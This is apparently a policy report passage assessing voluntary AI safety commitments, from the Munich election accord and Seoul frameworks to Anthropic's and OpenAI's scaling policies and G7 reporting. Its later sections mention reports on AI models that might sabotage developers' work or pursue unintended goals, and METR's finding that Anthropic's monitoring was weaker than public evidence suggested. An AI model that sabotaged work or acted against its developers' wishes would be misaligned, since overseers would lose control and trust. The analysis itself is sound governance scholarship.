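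After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep to the pledge. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building AI responsibly, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article includes no answer from the other seven, and the White House did not respond. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the pledge covered. He may well be right, but in that case the pledge was not the reason they kept investing.

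Anthropic's case shows how easily a company can remove a pledge from public view. Wang and colleagues present one of Anthropic's web pages, which matched its commitments with its actions, as a model for other companies. By early March 2025, Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its transparency hub, apparently without notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the Midas Project, a watchdog group, with spotting the change. The group found it by chance, and no official had the job of checking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). His statement did not show whether the company had kept them.

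When Trump announced a voluntary accord of his own with AI companies in 2026, Sanger noted how closely it echoed the Biden pledge.

### The Munich accord on elections

The election accord covered a narrower subject and had an end date. Technology companies announced it on February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. More than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to hold elections that year. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) committed its signatories to eight steps "through 2024".

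The accord had 27 signatories, some of which joined after the announcement. They included AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, social platforms such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X, security firms such as McAfee, and the chip designer ARM. They agreed to develop ways of identifying AI-generated material, assess their models for the risk of election deception, and look for deceptive material on their platforms and respond to it. They also agreed to share good practice with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

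The accord covered only convincing audio, video and images that fake what a candidate or election official said or did, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover written text, so a company whose chatbot gave voters a wrong polling date in writing did not breach it. The signatories also excluded models meant for research and those sold mainly to businesses.

Many of the commitments were loosely worded. Companies promised "seeking to detect" deceptive material and "working toward attaching" machine-readable labels to it, "as appropriate". A platform that made little effort to find such material, and found none, had arguably kept its promise. Some of this caution was justified. No detection method catches every fake, and a platform that removes too much may suppress satire or ordinary political speech, which the signatories undertook to protect. A chip designer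 and a social network also cannot sensibly make the same promises. Still, the loose wording made it difficult to say what would count as a breach.

The conference coordinates the signatories and hosts their meetings, but the accord gave it no power to audit or sanction them. The signatories also did not agree on a common measure of progress. Only the sixth promise, "providing transparency to the public", helped outsiders. It left each company to decide what to disclose and suggested publishing policies or research updates.

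### Taking the companies at their word

A year later the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute that had praised the accord at its launch, examined how the companies had followed it. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when the companies could report their progress. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published progress updates in September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request to all 27 companies in December.

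The researchers rated each reply against each of the eight commitments as met, partly met, or not reported. They added a "not applicable" rating, so ARM, for example, did not have to show a policy on deceptive posts. For the overall table, they used each company's best rating from the three occasions. They did not check whether the companies' claims were true.

The Brennan Center and Wang and colleagues both treat silence as a failure to show compliance. The Brennan Center had a stronger case, because the Munich signatories had promised to keep the public informed. A company that disclosed nothing for a year broke at least that promise, though one that published a policy elsewhere might have kept it. The Brennan Center was about as lenient as an assessor could be on the claims companies did make. Its ratings measure what companies said about themselves, so they are probably too high for those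 that wrote good letters.

The results were still poor. About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, the replies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, compared with 75 percent for the replies to Warner alone. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

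Companies may have answered Warner at a higher rate than the Brennan Center because a committee chairman can call hearings and propose laws, powers that a policy institute lacks. Timing probably mattered too, since Warner wrote before the American election and the Brennan Center wrote after it, when the accord had only weeks left to run.

Many answers gave outsiders little to judge. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, without describing what they did. Stability AI cited its membership in an industry initiative on authentic content, but gave no example of a contribution. Google, by contrast, listed items that an outsider could in principle check: its spending on media literacy, the information panels it had built for elections, and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

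The Brennan Center concluded that optional reporting had let many companies gain goodwill from signing without accounting for what they did next. This is close to pure free-riding. The center found that some signatories had done plenty of good work, but outsiders could not tell how much of it the accord had caused, or confirm most of what the companies reported.

The 2024 elections don't settle whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election. The signatories' precautions may explain this, or the threat may have been smaller than people had feared. Nobody collected data that could show which explanation is right, such as how many deceptive items each platform found and how quickly it acted.

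The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors. This would provide the audit power that the Munich accord lacked and reduce any single company's influence over its auditors, although companies could still stop paying.

### What became of the accord

The accord's eight steps expired at the end of 2024. That November, the Munich Security Conference brought signatories and senior decision-makers together in Rio de Janeiro. In February 2025 it helped hold a roundtable where 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society discussed the accord and the future of AI in elections. That is the latest event listed on the conference's page about the accord.

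Some of the election work continued after the Munich accord expired in 2024. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's transparency hub still describes how the company tests its models for election misuse and directs users to official voting information, and it links this work to the accord. The page links Anthropic's other safety practices to several later codes, but not to the 2023 White House pledge, which has no end date.

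## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

In May 2024, three months after the Munich accord, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen AI companies to promise that each would write its own safety framework and keep to it. The governments announced these Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

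### What the companies agreed in Seoul

Each company promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

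This was a much bigger promise than the White House pledge of 2023, which never asked a company to hold a model back. The Seoul text also repeats most of the White House commitments, including red-teaming, guarding model weights and marking AI-generated audio and images.

The companies nevertheless kept control of almost every decision that determines how strict the promise is. They choose the thresholds, with input from their governments "as appropriate", run the tests and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if they judge that publishing it would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society. No office is responsible for checking the frameworks, and a company that publishes none faces no penalty.

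The companies did make two commitments that outsiders could use. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they promised to publish their reasons whenever they changed their approach.

Even supporters of the commitments expected regulation as well. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments laid a foundation for national laws.

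### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest one to check. Four more companies joined after the summit, making twenty signatories. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also leaves out IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on devices. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still counted eight signatories that had not complied in June 2026, more than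 a year after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

All the signatories promised to publish a framework, and Cohere, Magic and Naver wrote one without being among the leading developers. Some of the eight may still think the promise doesn't apply to them, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company such as Samsung could say it builds none.

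### How one if-then commitment worked

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) contains an if-then commitment that the company later had to act on.

The "if" was a capability Anthropic called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would have this capability if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. The "then" was a pair of safeguards called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. One had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the other had to protect its weights from thieves other than states.

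Anthropic also said it would consider a full assessment for this capability necessary when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model it had fully assessed, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. It would also consider one necessary after six months' worth of improvements to an existing model. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

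Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later reported that complying with the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It described the cost to the company as reasonable.

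This is probably the best evidence that a safety framework has changed what a company did, but it comes from Anthropic itself. Some rivals also built similar classifiers. They may have followed Anthropic's example, as Anthropic believes, or the industry may already have been moving toward such classifiers.

The same episode shows how much freedom the company had. In May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security safeguard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. That argument is reasonable, but the company was narrowing a required safeguard just as the condition that triggered the requirement was being met. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to "act promptly to reduce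 interim risk to acceptable levels", and it would have decided for itself which levels were acceptable.

### What SaferAI found in the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve published frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it defines and measures acceptable risk, what precautions it takes, and who makes and checks its decisions. They scored every company on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and published the reasoning behind each score.

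| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Precautions | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
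| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best wording on each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that most industries take decades to reach. The last row is more useful for judging the companies. A company that copied the best wording from its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies therefore can't easily argue that stronger promises are impractical, because a competitor has usually made them already.

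The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could adopt practices from banks and airlines. Eight of the twelve frameworks did not provide for an executive responsible for risk, and seven did not mention internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Precautions against losing control of a model were weaker still, with a median of 6 percent, though this is more excusable because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough.

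The ranking should be treated with some caution. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study also measured only what companies had written, so a company could score well on promises it did not keep. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

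Companies may also find it easier to make promises they never expect to have to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leaders in capability. Smaller companies may have written better rules, but a company far from building a dangerous model also gives up little by promising to hold one back.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has 33 indicators in six domains, so a company's framework is only part of its score. Google DeepMind ranks ahead of Meta on the index, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Meta described in more detail than Google DeepMind how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release, but the wider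 assessments also gave credit for safety research and published test results. The wider assessments are therefore a better guide to how safely a company behaves, and the SaferAI scores are a better guide to how firm its promises are.

### Why a breach is hard to identify

A journalist who suspects that a company has broken its framework must establish that the model reached a threshold, that the company had promised to do something in that case, and that it failed to do it. Vague wording can make any of these impossible to establish.

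All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying what would count. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not reach it if a rival's model could do the same harm. Companies may also leave their response unclear even when the threshold is clear. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", a commitment that would be almost impossible to breach. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for models with high capability without committing to use them.

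Companies can write more precise rules, as Amazon did for security. Its security rules fill nearly three pages and name particular encryption standards, so an auditor could check whether Amazon uses them. Safeguards against the misuse of AI models have not had the decades that computer security has had to develop such standards, so some vagueness about them is honest. A company that named exact measures for a model three generations away would probably name the wrong ones, and companies that treat a framework as a way to learn can reasonably leave room for judgment. But that room makes the framework much less useful to anyone trying to hold the company to its commitments.

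Another difficulty comes from measuring risk against competitors. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it would add to the risk from rivals' models. Suppose that each developer may add up to a share m of the risk that already exists. If the existing risk is r, then after n releases that each use the full allowance it will be

r(1 + m)ⁿ.

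If m, the increase in risk allowed per release, is 5 percent, ten such releases raise the risk by 63 percent while complying with the rule. No company has published a figure like this, and real releases do not add risk in equal steps, but the example shows how a limit can rise without anyone breaking it. The Frontier Model Forum defends flexible thresholds, arguing that fixed ones could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Because both points can be true, Stelling and colleagues think the companies may need some way to coordinate.

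Companies can also rewrite their promises. Two did so during SaferAI's research, and both weakened parts of their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in its February draft, including thresholds for hacking that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded.

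Google DeepMind originally described one danger level as a model that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version of its safety framework refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though a company may have good reasons for them, and its internal practice may not have changed. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons when they changed their approach, so an unexplained weakening is arguably a breach of those commitments, even if it doesn't breach the company's own framework.

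### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic explained the changes to its own safety policy at length. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. By 2025 it was describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

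The commitment was never quite as firm as it sounded, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global disaster. In the second version it broadened this exception and put it in a footnote. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, although it would have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

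Anthropic had already fallen short of some of its own rules. In October 2024 it reported on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies admit such lapses without being asked, so the report counts in Anthropic's favour. But the company also set its own new deadline, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

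Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026, and amended it four times by July. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk without adequate safeguards | No training or deployment | Delay only in specified competitive situations, though Anthropic may choose to pause at any time |
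| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic keeps a set of basic protections and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
| Protecting the most capable models from theft by states | Required | Recommended to the industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI that doubles the pace of progress |
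| Public account of risk | Key material on tests and releases | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally |

Anthropic now commits itself to delay in two situations involving models that have passed the new research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A binding promise would matter most in that race, because the temptation to skip precautions would be strongest, but keeping it would also hurt Anthropic the most.

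The company's main reason for the change is that one developer pausing alone might not make the world safer. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to study the most advanced models. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic also describes practical problems. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the security needed at higher levels may be beyond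 any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it will not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive obligations. Under the new rules, the company can admit that a risk is high and still proceed if it explains why.

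But an admission of high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise would have, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety promises from any AI company as worthless. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually because no clear line marks the point at which to stop.

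The timing gives critics another argument. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. In the meantime, it had published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore did not avoid the reporting, but it did remove a rule that would soon have been hard to satisfy.

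On November 18, 2026, nine months after the revision, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

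Withdrawing a promise can therefore damage a company's reputation. But the company criticized in this case had the highest-scoring framework in the SaferAI study and had explained its changes most fully. A company that never clearly promised to pause could not be criticized in the same way, so others may conclude that it is safer to promise less.

### A pause outside the rules

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused public releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but continued its smaller-scale research.

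The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the company's training delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, it supports Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone cannot slow the field much. But Amodei's stated purpose was to make the company better prepared for those capabilities, and six weeks of security work could help with that even if the rest of the industry did not slow down.

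The delay also weakens the claim that a company in a close race cannot stop without falling too far behind. Anthropic managed a six-week pause, although it chose the length itself and could end the pause at any time. A promise to stop for as long as the risk remained too high would have been far more demanding.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed a few months after Anthropic's framework. In the trial version of December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release only models graded medium or lower. The April 2025 version replaced these grades. A model that reaches "High" capability now needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The release decision was previously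 tied to a published grade and now depends more on a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

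These conditions make the clause much better than an unconditional right to follow competitors, and the promised public announcement gives outsiders something to check. But the clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If a rival had very weak safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have stronger ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

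OpenAI's leaders make the decisions under the framework, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, which is a real check but one entirely inside the company. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well in the SaferAI study for having a board committee that oversees risk.

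### Outside reviewers by invitation

Some companies have given outsiders more access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material Anthropic shared. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to be changed to match. In May, METR went through a similar process with Anthropic's February report on the danger that AI might automate AI research. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence can evidently get a company to rewrite its account of a risk, even with no power over the company.

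Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might act against its wishes. Other leading developers, such as xAI, did not take part, and an outside reviewer cannot require a company to participate.

METR published its most critical assessment in October 2026. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

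METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside access, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting a critic see the examples and publish its conclusion.

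Anthropic has made only part of this practice an obligation. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it must obtain an outside review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up outside its board, may also ask for a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic conducted the review. That goes further than the twelve frameworks SaferAI examined, in which no company had promised not to interfere. Still, a review that a company can choose not to repeat gives the public less assurance than a required one, and Anthropic has revised its definition of the research threshold twice since February.

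Reviewers also depend on what a company's staff feel able to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

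Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company that lets reviewers see its secrets needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break such rules with good intentions. But if staff are unsure what they may share, they will probably withhold things from reviewers that the company would have allowed. The SaferAI researchers gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent for whistleblower protection because it mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. Anthropic and G42, which offered anonymous reporting, each scored 90 percent.

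## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting scheme

The companies that signed in Seoul each decided what to put in their own frameworks, so outsiders had to devise a scoring system to compare them. The G7, a forum of seven large democracies, had published its own code seven months earlier, and later introduced a common set of questions for organisations that want to show how they follow it. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy body in Paris, publishes the answers online, but nobody checks whether they are true.

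### The eleven actions

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process when it hosted the G7 summit in May 2023, and the leaders agreed the code that October. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions:

1. Test systems for risks before and after release, and reduce those risks.
2. Look for faults and misuse once a system is in use.
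3. Publish each system's capabilities and limits.
4. Share information about incidents and dangers.
5. Write and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models and data from theft.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on safety.
9. Build AI for problems such as climate change and health.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, including in training data.

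Much of this repeats the White House commitments of July 2023, including prizes for outsiders who find faults and the risk of models copying themselves. The wording is just as loose. Organisations should act "as appropriate", "where technically feasible" and in proportion to the risk. The code's only outright ban is on systems that, among other things, "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Read literally, that is stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul, but the code doesn't define a substantial risk, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the rule.

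The G7 presented the code as a stopgap while governments worked on lasting rules. It also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code, which neither the White House nor the Munich conference had done for their pledges.

### How the reporting works

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design monitoring for the code of conduct. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a working group of G7 officials oversaw the drafting, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested the questions that summer. The reporting scheme opened on February 7, 2025.

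*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a review of the first round by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, describes the original questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). It had 39 questions under seven headings, covering risk assessment, security, public reporting on systems, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Both developers and organisations that only use advanced AI could report if they were in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

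The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. It states on its public list of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations send. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

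The reporting scheme's rules include a small sanction. The OECD may remove an organisation from the web page of participants if it fails to report for more than a year, knowingly gives inaccurate information, or acts inconsistently with what it reported. But the OECD does not look for false answers, so someone else would have to find one and tell the OECD. Removal would probably do a company little harm, because the OECD stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

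### Who has reported

| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 20 organisations in the pilot |
| April 2025 | 19 reports |
| End of 2025 | 25 reports |
| End of November 2026 | 60 reports from 44 organisations |

The 60 reports include second reports from 16 of the first 25 organisations to report. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not reported for more than a year.

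Four of the most important developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have reported in both rounds. Meta and xAI have never reported. Mistral, the leading French developer, pledged in May 2026 to report but had not done so by the end of November. Only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Some of the organisations missing from the list were not eligible to report. No Chinese developer appears on it, and the eligibility rules seem to exclude them. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not report, including the United Arab Emirates, home to the Seoul signatories G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The rules allowed Meta, xAI and Nvidia to report, but they did not. Even among the 17 organisations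 that helped to design the questionnaire, fewer than half had filed a report by the time of the Brookings review.

Public pledges to report have a mixed record. Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All of them eventually filed, although Amazon was half a year late. In May 2026, more than 50 organisations, whose names the OECD published, promised to use the revised questionnaire. About 20 had used it six months later. The OECD has moved the deadline for reports to count towards its next analysis from September 1, 2026 to January 15, 2027.

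### What the first answers showed

The OECD studied 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. According to the OECD's summary (2025), larger technology firms had more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and some used AI to test AI. Tools for tracing AI-generated material, such as watermarks, were rare outside a few large firms.

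According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier post on the first 19 reports, companies that sell to consumers often publish safety information about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tend to share it privately with clients. Openness about training data varied widely.

These findings describe what organisations wrote. A large firm may have better practices than a small one, or it may just have more staff to describe them. The finding on watermarks is more credible because the companies had little to gain from admitting a gap.

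The Brookings review was relatively sympathetic to the scheme but still found the reports hard to use. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the scheme's designers and users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all report to the scheme, fund Brookings, and one reviewer had joined Amazon by the time the review was published. Brookings disclosed both facts, and neither seems to have softened the main criticisms.

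The biggest problem was that the reports covered different things. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers and six as users of other firms' AI, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. Lengths ranged from 9 pages, for a tiny German consultancy, to 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, and that of a micro-enterprise offering research and education services was 13.

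The reviewers suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may disclose less than they could in such reports because they prefer to refer readers to documents they already control. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links. A company can rewrite a linked page later, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what it claimed in 2025.

Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?" and received a general yes. Organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate current practices from planned ones. A customer choosing between two suppliers would learn that both have a risk process but not which process works better.

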